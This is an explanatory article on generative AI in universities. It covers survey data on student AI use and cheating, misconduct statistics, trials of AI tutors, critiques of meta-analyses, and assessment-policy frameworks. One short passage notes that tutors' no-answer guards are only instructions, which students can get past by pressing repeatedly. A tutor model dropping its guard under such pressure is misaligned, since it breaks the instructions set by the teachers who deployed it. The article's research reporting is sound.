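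Larger surveys provide less information about cheating. In the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), 88% of 27,284 students in 35 countries used AI in their learning. The Council, an alliance of universities and companies, had found 86% in 2024 among 3,839 students in 16 countries, according to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2024). The two-point rise is weak evidence of growth. The global survey draws on the Council's *AI in Higher Education Latin America Survey 2026* (2026), which had 22,941 student respondents, so probably more than four in five of the students in the global survey are Latin American. Use was 92% in that region and only 65% in the United States and Canada.

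Among the AI users the Council surveyed, 43% said they usually used AI to draft work, which could mean anything from an outline to a finished essay. Students may trust each other less than these numbers warrant. About 60% worried that classmates might misuse AI to gain an unfair advantage, as did 73% in the United States and Canada.

In 2025 the trade publication Inside Higher Ed surveyed 1,047 students at 166 American colleges, and 85% used generative AI for coursework, according to eWeek's *85% of Students Now Use AI, Calling It a '24/7 Tutor'*. That is 20 points above the Council's 65% for the United States and Canada. The gap is a warning that such figures depend heavily on who answers and what they count as AI. Academica's *Inside Higher Ed survey outlines student opinions on AI* reports that 97% of the students wanted colleges to respond to AI cheating, though they preferred clear rules,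 oral exams and in-class essays to detection software and bans.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) reports the most careful American survey, but it covers only Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont. Contractor and Reyes emailed all 2,760 students between December 2024 and February 2025. From 634 responses, weighted to match the mix of majors, they estimated that 82.7% of students used AI during the semester. A student newspaper poll a few months later, with different wording and more respondents, found 85.2%, which suggests that the estimate does not depend much on who chose to answer.

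At Middlebury, 25.2% of AI users said they used it to write essays, which is about one in five of all students. That is well above the UK figure for pasting in unedited AI text and close to the figure for AI text that students had edited. "Writing essays" can cover both practices.

Contractor and Reyes also asked how likely students would be to use AI under different rules. With no restrictions, 52.5% said they were likely or extremely likely to use it, compared with 13.3% under an outright ban. The second number may be the clearest figure on cheating in any of the surveys, because using AI under a ban breaks a rule whatever the student thinks of it, though it measures only stated intentions. Middlebury has no college-wide policy, and 19% of the students said that the AI rules in their courses were unclear, so some will break them by accident.

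### How far to trust the answers

All of these figures rely on students telling the truth about something that might get them expelled. To check their results, Contractor and Reyes compared them with two studies of actual chatbot conversations, one of academic conversations with Anthropic's Claude and the other of ChatGPT logs that undergraduates had volunteered. The mix of uses was broadly similar, with explanations, summaries and editing all common. They conclude that students' wish to look good does not fully explain the pattern in their results.

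A similar mix of uses is weak evidence of how common any one use is, and students who volunteer their logs have presumably thought about what is in them. Isley and colleagues used a detector to estimate that 56% of applicants to one master's programme had submitted at least one mainly AI-written essay, although all had signed a statement denying AI use. These applicants differ from the undergraduates in polls, but 56% is far higher than the rates that students admit to.

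HEPI's 12% is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of UK students who have handed in unedited AI text. It isn't a minimum for the share who cheated, because some of the 12% had permission. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that universities increasingly encourage or require AI in some assessments.

### Why overall cheating barely moved

A well-known result from Stanford University seems to conflict with these findings. Researchers there, including Victor Lee and Denise Pope, had been surveying American high-school students about cheating since long before ChatGPT. In a typical year, 60% to 70% admitted to at least one kind of cheating in the previous month, and the share was about the same in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. No university survey of similar quality covers the same period. The closest is Packback's *Generation AI*, a January 2026 survey of nearly 700 American college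 students, which reports rates of academic dishonesty in line with historical ones. However, Packback sells software to colleges, and historical rates vary so widely that many results would be in line with them.

The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT gave existing cheats an easier method and led few other students to start, at least at first. A pupil who copied a friend's homework in 2022 and a chatbot's in 2023 counts as one cheat in each year. But a yes-or-no question about the past month doesn't measure how much each student cheats. Two-thirds already answered yes, and any of them who went from copying one problem set a term to delegating every essay would still count once. That student would distort grades much more than one who only switched from copying a friend to copying a chatbot.

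Changing definitions of cheating probably hide some of the change as well. In HEPI's polls, the share of students who consider it acceptable to put AI text straight into assessed work rose from 3% to 15% in two years. People who don't consider something cheating are less likely to report it when a survey asks about cheating. Under-reporting may also have grown, since pupils had heard for months that schools were trying to detect AI use, though a constant amount of lying would not affect the trend.

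In my reading of the figures, timing matters more than either. The Stanford result describes the first months after ChatGPT's release, while the big jump in UK students' use of AI for assessed work, from 53% to 88%, came between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. The flat cheating rate in 2023 is good evidence against the early fear that ChatGPT had quickly turned honest pupils into cheats, but very weak evidence about cheating in 2026.

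### The cases universities recorded

Official misconduct figures are the furthest from actual use, despite looking precise. The Guardian sent freedom-of-information requests to 155 British universities, and 131 supplied at least some data. The results, published in June 2025, showed almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in the academic year 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Partial figures for 2024–25 pointed to about 7.5 per 1,000.

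Over the same period, proven cases of ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 students in 2019–20 to 15.2 in 2023–24, and were expected to fall further, to around 8.5. Because AI cases rose as plagiarism cases fell, this is some of the best evidence that university students substituted AI for copying. But the figures count only the cheating that universities caught. If students switched from copying, which text-matching software finds easily, to AI, which it cannot find, AI cases would rise by less than plagiarism cases fell. Total cheating could then have risen considerably while total proven cases fell.

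The recorded rate is also far below what students admit. In 2023–24, universities proved 5.1 cases per 1,000 students, while HEPI's poll found that 30 per 1,000 had at some point put wholly unedited AI text into assessed work. A case is counted only if a marker notices it and decides it is worth reporting, a panel finds it proven, and the university records it under AI. Proving a case is hard when the main evidence is a detector's score, and more than a quarter of the universities that answered the Guardian did not yet have a separate category for AI cases that year.

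The Reading result gives a rough idea of how many cases can be lost at the first step, when markers decide which scripts to flag. Suppose 80 students in every 1,000 each hand in one fully AI-written script in a year, and markers flag 6% of those scripts. About five students per 1,000 would come under suspicion, before any panel had cleared anyone. This is close to the recorded rate, but partly by luck, because real students submit many scripts, edit some of them, and face markers who vary a great deal. Still, a conviction rate of around half a percent is about what one would expect if the great majority of AI-written work went unnoticed.

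For the same reason, a count can rise without more cheating if markers have started to look for it, or if a university has bought a detector or added a new category to a form. Timothy Main's count at Conestoga College probably reflected both more cheating and more vigilance, as national totals do. Comparisons between universities are even less reliable, since a university with a high rate may just be better at catching students.

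Students overestimate the risk of being caught. The share who thought their institution could spot AI in assessed work rose from 65% in 2023 to 76% a year later, after the Reading results had appeared. This belief may have discouraged some AI use. In the 2025 report, 53% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, more than gave any other reason, but this fell to 42% a year later. If the deterrent depends on students overestimating detection, it will weaken as they learn from each other how often AI use goes unnoticed.

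### Plagiarism when nobody has been copied

In summer 2023, Reading's ordinary misconduct policy already covered the use of AI in exams, because it required that the work be the student's own. Other universities tried to fit AI into their definition of plagiarism, but it fits badly because that definition concerns another person's words or ideas. A chatbot is not a person, and the text it produces is usually new. The researchers at Reading could generate a second essay on the same question that was not a copy of the first.

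Plagiarism has always covered more than one wrong. A student who copies from a journal article denies the author credit, misleads the instructor about who did the work, and gets a grade for a skill they have not shown. Because copying did all three at once, universities rarely had to say which one they were punishing. Essay mills had already separated these wrongs, because a ghostwriter is paid and wants no credit. When a student submits AI-written text, the instructor is still misled and the grade is still unearned, but there is no author to deny credit. One could argue that credit is owed to the writers whose work the model was trained on, but nobody can say which of them contributed to a given paragraph.

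A citation is therefore a much weaker remedy. A student who discloses that ChatGPT wrote an essay deceives nobody, but the instructor still learns nothing about what the student can do. Many students also don't know how to cite AI. At Middlebury, only 31.4% said they knew how to do it properly.

Generative AI also changes what counts as proof, because there is no source to compare with the essay. Scarfe and colleagues end their paper by asking which parts of it GPT-4 might have written, and how a suspicious reader could prove it if they denied it. To prove AI use without a confession, an accuser can only examine how the work was produced, by looking at drafts or questioning the student. Some of the Reading markers' suspicions, however, concerned references that did not seem to exist. Citing an invented source is misconduct whether the student or the AI invented it, and a marker can establish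 it with a library search, without determining who wrote the essay.

Cases are hardest to judge when the submitted work contains no AI-written sentences. In HEPI's latest poll, 40% of students had asked AI to suggest ideas for research and 39% had used it to structure their thoughts. Taken literally, a rule against borrowing "words or ideas" covers both, although students have always taken ideas from friends and lecturers without a footnote, and 46% consider AI suggestions for research ideas acceptable in assessed work. A rule about words alone forbids a student to work out an argument and let a chatbot phrase two paragraphs of it, but allows another to take the whole argument from a chatbot and reword it. If the assignment was meant to teach students to build an argument, the second student has skipped more of that work.

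## 2023 to 2025: trials of AI tutors and chatbots in courses

The most common use of AI in HEPI's latest poll was explaining concepts, which students would also ask a human tutor to do. Universities have never been able to afford much human tutoring, and even the cheap German programme that Hardt and colleagues tested held sessions only every other week. A chatbot answers at any hour and costs very little per student, so from early 2023 many teachers and companies hoped it would give every student a tutor.

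People who expressed this hope often cited Bloom's figure of two standard deviations. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, a paper about four chatbots for pharmacy students, takes its title from that figure. Students who used one of the chatbots scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and keen students are more likely to try a chatbot in the first place.

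### How a guarded tutor works

A general chatbot is a poor tutor by default because its developers train it to be helpful, and the most obviously helpful reply to a homework question is the answer. A guarded tutor is a chatbot set up to give hints and ask questions without giving complete answers. Its builder usually starts from the same model as a general chatbot and adds instructions that the model receives with every student message.

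Gregory Kestin built PS2 Pal, one of the first generative AI tutors, for an introductory physics course at Harvard. KQED reported that he instructed the model to keep its replies brief, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before it gave the answer.

Instructions cannot ensure that a model gets the physics right, and the models of 2023 still made calculation mistakes. A hint based on a wrong solution can be worse than no hint. Developers therefore also give the model material from a teacher, such as worked solutions, common mistakes and a hint for each mistake. Kestin gave PS2 Pal the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. If a student asks for the acceleration of a block on a ramp, an open chatbot sets out the whole derivation, while a guarded tutor asks which forces act on the block. If the student forgets friction, the tutor gives the hint the teacher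 wrote for that mistake.

This is close to what VanLehn saw expert human tutors do. But the guard against giving away answers is only text, and it can fail. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways answers leak. The model may reveal too much in the course of ordinary help, or a student may keep pressing until it gives the answer.

### Harvard: an AI tutor against a good class

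In autumn 2023 Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared PS2 Pal with the course's normal teaching. They split the 194 students, mostly future life scientists, into two groups for two lessons in consecutive weeks. In the first week one group had the lesson in class while the other worked through a parallel lesson at home with the tutor, and in the second week the groups swapped. Because every student had both kinds of lesson, a difference in ability between the groups could not by itself explain the result.

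Students averaged 4.4 on a test after a lesson with an AI tutor and 3.6 after a class, according to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Their gain over the test before the lesson was about twice as large with the tutor, which implies a starting score of around 2.8 and gains of about 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. They also reported more engagement and motivation with the tutor.

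The comparison was demanding. Kestin doesn't lecture much. Students first work on problems with their peers and get feedback, and explanations come afterwards. This style of teaching, called active learning, had been improved many times in the course.

The trial does not show why the tutor did better. Kestin and Miller credit personal feedback and the freedom to work at one's own pace, but students at home with good written materials could also have set their own pace without AI. Each test covered one lesson, so the results don't show what students would have remembered in the final exam. The Hechinger Report noted that results from a single Harvard course may not apply to students elsewhere. Kestin does not want to replace in-person teaching. He and his colleagues suggest using the tutor to introduce new material at home, which would leave class time for harder problems.

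### Türkiye: better practice, worse exams

The trial that most changed the debate took place in a secondary school in Türkiye. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 pupils practise mathematics in class with either an open chatbot based on GPT-4, a guarded tutor based on the same model, or only their books and notes. The guarded tutor had solutions and hints from teachers. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI.

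Pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group on the practice problems and 17% lower on the exam. These are relative changes, so if the control group averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, the open-chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Pupils with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and had no similar drop on the exam.

The trial showed that better work with AI is not necessarily a sign of learning, which had been a natural assumption until then. The same pupils, working on the same material, did better in practice with the chatbot and worse on the exam without it, so a study that measured only the practice problems would have reported a large benefit. The guarded tutor avoided this harm, but its result is often overstated. Its pupils did far better in practice than those who used a book, but only about as well on the exam.

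Secondary pupils may differ from undergraduates, who are older and have chosen their subject. But these pupils practised in a classroom with a teacher present, while university students mostly practise alone and have more opportunity to take the answer and move on.

### Copying answers and asking for explanations

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) studied the same problem at university level. They first looked at 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They couldn't observe who had used ChatGPT for the weekly homework, so they had the ChatGPT model of the time answer every question 50 times and measured how closely each student's code resembled the most similar answer.

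Students whose code matched ChatGPT's exactly scored 0.18 higher on that question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.02 lower on every later one. Some students may write code that resembles ChatGPT's without copying it, so Lehmann and colleagues also used ChatGPT outages, which cut off access for whoever happened to be working at the time. With that method, they estimated a loss of 0.06 per copied answer. The size is hard to believe, because 17 copied answers would reduce even a perfect grade to zero, and the average homework grade was 0.95. The direction is more credible, and both methods showed a loss.

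In June 2024, researchers ran two laboratory experiments at a German university with students who mostly had no experience with the programming language Python. Participants had 45 minutes to work through 24 short lessons, each with an exercise, and took a 20-question test before and after. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT during the lessons but not during the tests, and everyone earned one euro for each correct answer on the final test. In the first experiment, the laboratory's software unintentionally blocked copying and pasting. The researchers repeated the experiment three weeks later with copying and pasting enabled.

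| Average number correct | First experiment: no AI | First experiment: ChatGPT | Copy and paste enabled: no AI | Copy and paste enabled: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before (of 20) | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Exercises during the lessons (of 24) | 15.1 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 18.0 |
| Test after (of 20) | 7.9 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Improvement between tests | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The ChatGPT groups improved more both times, by about 0.2 SD, but the samples of 107 and 69 participants were too small to distinguish either difference from zero or from the 0.3 SD gain from a good human tutor. When students could copy and paste, those with ChatGPT finished nearly four more exercises than those without but learned little, if any, more.

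Copying and pasting also raised the share of messages requesting a solution from 42% to 64% and lowered the share requesting an explanation from 31% to 18%. Across both experiments, students who asked for solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who asked for explanations understood the topics better but did not cover more of them. Students who already knew some programming benefited from ChatGPT, while those who knew least were worse off with it.

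These last findings come from exploratory analyses, and students chose what to ask, so those who wanted explanations may have been more interested in programming. The evidence that copy and paste affected requests is stronger, although it comes from comparing two sessions held three weeks apart. It suggests that a small inconvenience can lead students to use AI as a tutor instead of delegating work to it.

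### A chatbot offered to thousands

*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of an optional AI tutor in a free online programming course from Stanford University. The researchers randomly offered a GPT-4 chat inside the course website to 3,581 of 5,831 active students, who came from 146 countries and were 31 years old on average. They had instructed the chat not to give direct solutions. Nine days after offering the chat, the course held an optional four-hour exam.

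Only 14.2% of the students with access used the chat before the exam. Of the students offered the chat, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the others, and homework completion fell by 4.6 percentage points. This surprised the researchers, because new features in the same course had always raised participation.

Using the chat cannot have caused most of that drop. Students who used it had the highest exam turnout, at 62.4%. If using the chat had been the only reason for the drop, about 92% of these students would have taken the exam without it, which is hardly believable when fewer than half of all students took the exam. The likelier cause is the email announcing the chat, which presented GPT-4 as a tool that makes programming easier and also warned about its risks. Some readers may have concluded that learning to program was less worthwhile than they had thought, though the trial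 did not test this.

Among the students from the poorest countries, the offer seemed instead to raise exam participation, from 27.5% to 42.3%. There were only 180 of them, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Nie and colleagues estimate that using the chat raised exam scores by 6.8 points out of 100. Their estimate relies on the random offer of access, because keener students are more likely to try the chat, which would bias a simple comparison of users with non-users. The average score was 87.0 in the group with access and 86.1 in the group without it, a gap of 0.9 points. If the whole gap comes from the 14.2% who used the chat, they gained about 6.3 points (0.9 ÷ 0.142), close to the published figure.

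That reasoning holds only if the offer affected scores solely through use of the chat, but the offer also changed who took the exam. If it mainly discouraged weaker students from taking it, the average score would rise even if nobody learned anything from the chat. The drop in participation is therefore better established than the gain in scores.

### Two economics courses

Christian Rojas, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a longer trial with two colleagues. He taught two back-to-back sections of an upper-level antitrust course with the same lectures, assignments and exams. He encouraged the 29 students in the afternoon section to use tools such as ChatGPT, taught them how to use the tools well, and required them to disclose their use. He barred the 28 students in the other section from using AI and advised them on other ways to study. Both sections took exams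 on paper without notes or devices.

UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* reports that exam scores and final grades were about the same in both sections. Students in the AI section reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation, took part more in in-class quizzes, and were more satisfied. They also gave the instructor, Rojas, higher ratings for preparation and use of class time in the official course evaluations. Since evaluations count towards tenure, results like these would give instructors a reason to permit AI whether or not their students learned more.

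The finding that both sections scored the same is weak because they had only 29 and 28 students. Before any adjustment for earlier grades, a trial of that size would detect a true effect of 0.3 SD only about one time in five. Rojas, in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, acknowledges that the sample may have been too small and notes that the AI section scored slightly higher on almost every measure. He also reports that students in both sections could and did use AI on their take-home essays. The trial therefore compared guided, open use with a ban that some students ignored. A comparison with a course completely without AI would probably have been impossible to arrange.

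A second economics trial used ChatGPT only for exam preparation. *AI-Enhanced Test Preparation and Student Performance* (Milovanska-Farrington and Tomberlin, 2026) covered 95 students in three sections of an introductory microeconomics course in spring 2025. Before the third exam, students in one section had to have ChatGPT write extra practice questions, solve some of them, and compare their solutions with the chatbot's. Students in another section could do this for extra credit, and the third section had no such assignment. The sections averaged 70.3%, 71.3% and 71.4% on the exam, respectively. The researchers compared each section's change from earlier exams (a difference-in-differences) and found no significant effect. They suspect that some students completed the steps without trying to understand the questions, or spent time with the chatbot that they would otherwise have spent solving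 problems.

### Why early meta-analyses found large gains

While these trials were under way, other researchers combined the results of dozens of smaller studies and found much more positive effects. Deng and colleagues pooled 69 studies of ChatGPT in teaching, most at universities and many on language learning, and concluded that it improved academic performance and motivation. Wang and Fan reported an average gain in learning performance of 0.87 SD, roughly three times the benchmark for human tutoring.

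Some studies measured learning with final tests in which students could use AI. A higher score on such a test shows what a student and a chatbot can do together, as the practice result from Türkiye did. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, still includes two courses in which students could use AI in the exam. It rates the risk of bias as high for one and critical for the other.

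Another problem was the comparison group. A class that gets ChatGPT often also gets a redesigned lesson, more exercises or faster feedback, while the control class is taught as usual. Any gain may come from the feedback, which a teacher or an answer key could have supplied. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) criticised vague descriptions of the AI teaching, mismatched controls and tests with unclear links to lasting learning, using Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis as their example. They concluded that the gains "cannot, at this time, be confidently attributed to ChatGPT", and that the true benefit could be smaller or larger than the averages.

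Novelty could also inflate the results, as leotru notes when summarizing Deng and colleagues' work in *ChatGPT in the classroom*. Students may try harder for a few weeks because the tool is new, and in a short study that extra effort would look like an effect of the tool. Novelty doesn't always work this way, as Nie and colleagues' trial illustrates.

Publication bias also makes the average of published studies too high, even if each study was done honestly. Small studies give erratic results, and researchers and journals are more likely to publish the impressive ones. Statisticians can look for signs of this, such as small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, and adjust the average. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* adjusts Wang and Fan's data in this way and finds no evidence for an effect of ChatGPT. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence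 on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues pooled 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. They found strong evidence of severe publication bias, and differences between studies so extreme that a single average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular course.

One careful synthesis is more positive. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of mathematics learning updated as new studies appear, estimates the effect at 0.50 SD and finds slight evidence against publication bias. However, its range of plausible values runs from 0.00 to 0.72 SD, so the effect could be close to zero.

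*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) excludes weaker studies before averaging results. It keeps only randomised experiments on students with at least 50 participants, a control group without AI and a test taken without AI. Several of these trials had effects near zero. In a programming trial, students with ChatGPT or Iris, a tutor made for programming courses, did better than the control group on the exercise, but their gains on the supervised test differed from the control group's by −0.01 SD and −0.07 SD. In a physics course, three versions of AI help produced differences of 0.03 to 0.21 SD on the end-of-term exam, none of them statistically significant.

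### The reviews of autumn 2026

Education Week, an American newspaper about schools, published two articles on the quality of this research within nine days in November 2026. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) covered a review that describes the recent favourable meta-analyses as fatally flawed. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) then covered a Stanford University review that started from individual studies instead.

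For the Stanford review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a library of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 that could support a claim about cause and effect. For the latest batch, a language model first screened 868 papers and identified 201 as experiments or near-experiments. The researchers then read 97 of those and accepted 32. Their criteria were stricter than those of most meta-analyses, but most of the library consists of preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. The review is meant for schools, but it is also relevant to universities because most of the new studies of students took place in higher education.

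Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they have it do the work, and that neither use helps consistently. Several trials of AI tutoring found gains on tests taken without AI, including one by Contractor and Reyes that compared AI with traditional resources. Others found that AI tutors did no better than ordinary study materials or practice websites. Students often liked working with AI even when they learned no more, as in Rojas's class.

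In October 2026, Adak and colleagues reviewed a different set of papers, 88 studies of conversational AI tutors. In 77 of them, researchers evaluated the quality of the teaching, for instance by having people or another model rate the tutor's replies. Only 10 measured whether people learned anything, and one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new problems. Many of the 88 were never meant to measure learning, but there is still far more evidence that AI tutors' replies seem like good teaching than that people learn from them.

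### Which features seem to help

A guarded tutor is one that holds back answers, and the evidence for this approach is mixed. It prevented harm in Türkiye. But in an experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues include, 199 American college students did exercises with feedback from GPT-5. Those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better on the later test than those who first got encouragement and hints.

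The two results may differ because the American students received feedback on work they had already attempted, so the feedback corrected their thinking instead of replacing it. This can't be the whole explanation, because another trial found no significant benefit from making students attempt a task before they could use AI. The teachers' material may have mattered more than withholding answers. Walker and colleagues note that the Turkish tutor relied on guidance from teachers, whereas the hints in the American experiment came from the model.

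There is better evidence, mainly from schools, that the timing and order of practice matter. In a five-month Python course for 770 Taiwanese secondary pupils, everyone had the same AI tutor, but for some pupils a program chose the next exercise based on how they were working. These pupils scored 0.15 SD higher on an unaided exam than those who did the exercises in a fixed order. An AI tutor added to a mathematics website for American middle-school pupils produced a significant gain only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Similarly, the trials behind Bloom's figure used quizzes and corrections, which helped even without a tutor.

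AI tutoring may also work better when a person is involved. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) identifies having a human tutor involved as a key factor in school programmes. The clearest example is a trial with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15 (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform, had an AI model draft every message and an expert tutor check it. The tutors sent 76% of the messages with little or no change and found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts.

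After these sessions, pupils solved 66.2% of first questions on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after tutoring by a human alone and 56.2% after a written hint. The uncertainty range for the 5.5-point gap between the AI and human tutors runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in the AI's. Google was testing its own product. Tutors most often stepped in because the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience.

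### An open chatbot a tab away

That impatience is a problem for any guarded tutor outside a classroom. The pupils in Türkiye used the tool they were given, and the students at Harvard used PS2 Pal because it delivered the lesson. But university students doing homework can open an ordinary chatbot instead and get the full answer in seconds.

The uptake figures suggest that many students would rather not use a guarded tutor, or don't think of it. Six in seven students in the Stanford course ignored theirs. Only around 2% said after the course that they had used ChatGPT elsewhere, so in spring 2023 most of them were not using AI at all. Nearly all students now use it, so the same offer would face much more competition. Adak and colleagues report that in American schools, long-term access to Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, did not by itself lead pupils to have real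 tutoring conversations.

Instructors can make using the tutor part of the grade, but this only guarantees that students open it. Milovanska-Farrington and Tomberlin offered one section extra credit worth 7.5% of the exam for completing the ChatGPT exercise, and the published averages imply that 14 of its 34 students did so. In the section where the exercise was compulsory, students had to submit the whole conversation and their own solution, and they did no better on the exam than students who were not given the assignment.

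## 2023 to 2026: rules on AI use and assignments redesigned around it

Instructors can't make students use a guarded tutor at home, but they can tell them which uses of AI an assignment allows. After the bans of early 2023, a growing number of universities set such rules. *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (Furze, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a common sequence of silence, then bans, then more detailed rules, which universities in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India followed much as American ones did. *ChatGPT bans evolve into 'AI literacy' as colleges scramble* (Gecker, 2025) describes the same shift in the United States. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari collected, 24 allow AI within limits, 14 leave the decision to teaching staff, and 31 define categories of use.

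### Five levels of permitted use

British University Vietnam, a private university with about 2,500 students, went from penalising students over suspicious essays to permitting some uses of AI in roughly a year. Staff had noticed essays in much better English than their authors used in class, with odd phrasing and sources that nobody could find. Students said they had used translation or grammar software, but misconduct panels often didn't believe them and penalised them for misrepresenting their effort. In January 2023 the university told students that its existing rules already barred AI from written work. It then replaced the ban with a scale of permitted uses, which became one of the most widely copied in the world.

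The scale began as a blog post, *The AI Assessment Scale* (Furze, 2023), which proposed five levels from "no AI" to "full AI". Mike Perkins and others at the Vietnamese university asked to adapt them. An instructor picks a level for each assignment and tells the students what it permits. The levels were coloured from red through amber to green, which gave this kind of policy its nickname, the traffic light. *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (Perkins, Roe and Furze, 2024) dropped the colours and rewrote every level.

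| Level | Original scale | Revised scale (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI at any point | No AI, in a supervised setting |
| 2 | AI for ideas and structure, but no AI text in the final version | AI for planning, in a task that grades the planning |
| 3 | AI for editing, with the student's unedited original attached | AI for drafting too, with nothing attached |
| 4 | AI does parts of the task and the student evaluates the result | Full AI, graded on how well the student directs it |
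| 5 | Full AI, with no need to say which parts | Students and teachers invent new kinds of work with AI |

Most of the changes remove rules that instructors could not enforce. Perkins and colleagues dropped the requirement to attach an original because nobody could verify that the student had written it. They restricted level 1 to supervised work because declaring a take-home assignment AI-free no longer worked. (Furze's blog post had already tied that level to supervision, handwriting or exam conditions.) Their example for level 2 is a film-course storyboard worth 25% of the grade. Students may use AI on it because the instructor can judge how well they plan a sequence of shots whether or not they do.

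Furze and colleagues report a significant fall in misconduct cases involving AI in the Vietnamese pilot. This is weak evidence that students cheated less, because the ban had made every use of AI in written work an offence, while the scale permitted many uses. Cases would have fallen even if no student had changed their behaviour.

### Rules that nobody can check

The best-known objection to such scales is in *Talk is cheap*, by the Australian researchers Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025). They distinguish discursive changes, which are only instructions that students are free to ignore, from structural changes, which alter the task itself. Telling students "You may use AI to brainstorm but not to write" is a discursive change to an essay. Having them write part of the essay in class, or explain their reasoning aloud afterwards, is a structural one. The three researchers gave both examples in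 an article summarised in Academica's *Assessment must be redesigned, not just regulated, in the age of AI*.

Corbin and colleagues say that relying on instructions creates an "enforcement illusion". Drivers stop at a red light partly because a camera or a police officer may be watching, but nothing comparable enforces a red label on an assignment. According to Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’*, Corbin also criticises forms on which students declare their AI use, because instructors cannot verify the answers.

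That argument rests partly on the claim that no reliable detector exists, which is less true in 2026 than it used to be. But when students are allowed to brainstorm with AI, even a good detector can't show whether a student took the essay's whole argument from it and then wrote the sentences alone. The middle levels of any scale of permitted AI use depend on such distinctions, so better detectors would help enforce a "no AI text" rule but few others.

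Another problem with declarations is that a student who declares AI use invites closer scrutiny, while one who leaves the form blank usually risks nothing. Ansari found that disclosure was the main approach in 17 of the 55 documents, more than any other approach. Limited evidence suggests, however, that many students don't complete the required declarations, and Perkins and colleagues cite research in which students were reluctant to declare AI use even when it was allowed.

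Instructions do affect what many students do, though. In the Middlebury survey, only about 13% of students expected to use AI under a ban, far fewer than without restrictions. If they answered even roughly honestly, a ban would keep many students practising on their own. It would also put honest students at a disadvantage, since in a class of 100, the 87 or so who obeyed would be marked against about 13 who used AI anyway. Discursive rules can therefore protect a good deal of learning while making grades less fair and less reliable.

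Furze now largely agrees with his critics. *How (not) to use the AIAS* (Furze, 2025) lists using the scale for assessment security as the first major mistake universities make with it, since many students will respect a level but "a sizeable number won't". Furze wants instructors to choose a level and then redesign the brief, the marking criteria and the evidence they collect to fit it. The scale is still useful for telling students what an instructor expects.

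Most universities seem to have changed their instructions first. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) classifies most of the policies it lists as discursive. In *What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education*, Ransome (2026) complains that institutions still rely more on compliance and risk management than on new ways of teaching.

Individual instructors may have moved faster. In the survey behind *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), 39% of educators had changed their assessments substantially and another 39% slightly, often towards oral exams and supervised work. One educator who had not yet changed theirs had noticed students handing in working code while "not learning anything at all". According to *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 73.2% of students thought assessment had adapted to AI,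 but only 46.3% considered it appropriate now that AI use is widespread.

### Supervised and open tracks

The University of Sydney gave up on the middle levels. Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman set out its two-lane approach in 2023. Lane 1 consists of supervised assessments that establish what students can do themselves. In lane 2, which covers everything else, instructors assume that students will use AI and teach them to use it well. Liu and Bridgeman see "no viable middle ground" between the lanes, because an instructor cannot control AI use in any unsupervised task. Liu is also one of the three critics of traffic-light rules, so the criticism and this alternative to the rules come partly from the same person.

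Perkins and colleagues accept the point about unsupervised work but find two lanes too vague. A student told only that AI is allowed doesn't know whether the instructor wants them to use it for drafting, use it to check their reasoning, or direct it through the whole project. The two proposals are compatible if the lane determines whether the university can vouch for the student's own ability and the scale is used only for guidance within the open lane. Australia's higher-education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), has given some support to each. In a 2024 publication, it named the original scale as a possible tool for defining appropriate uses of AI, and Corbin and colleagues cite the agency when they describe Sydney's lanes.

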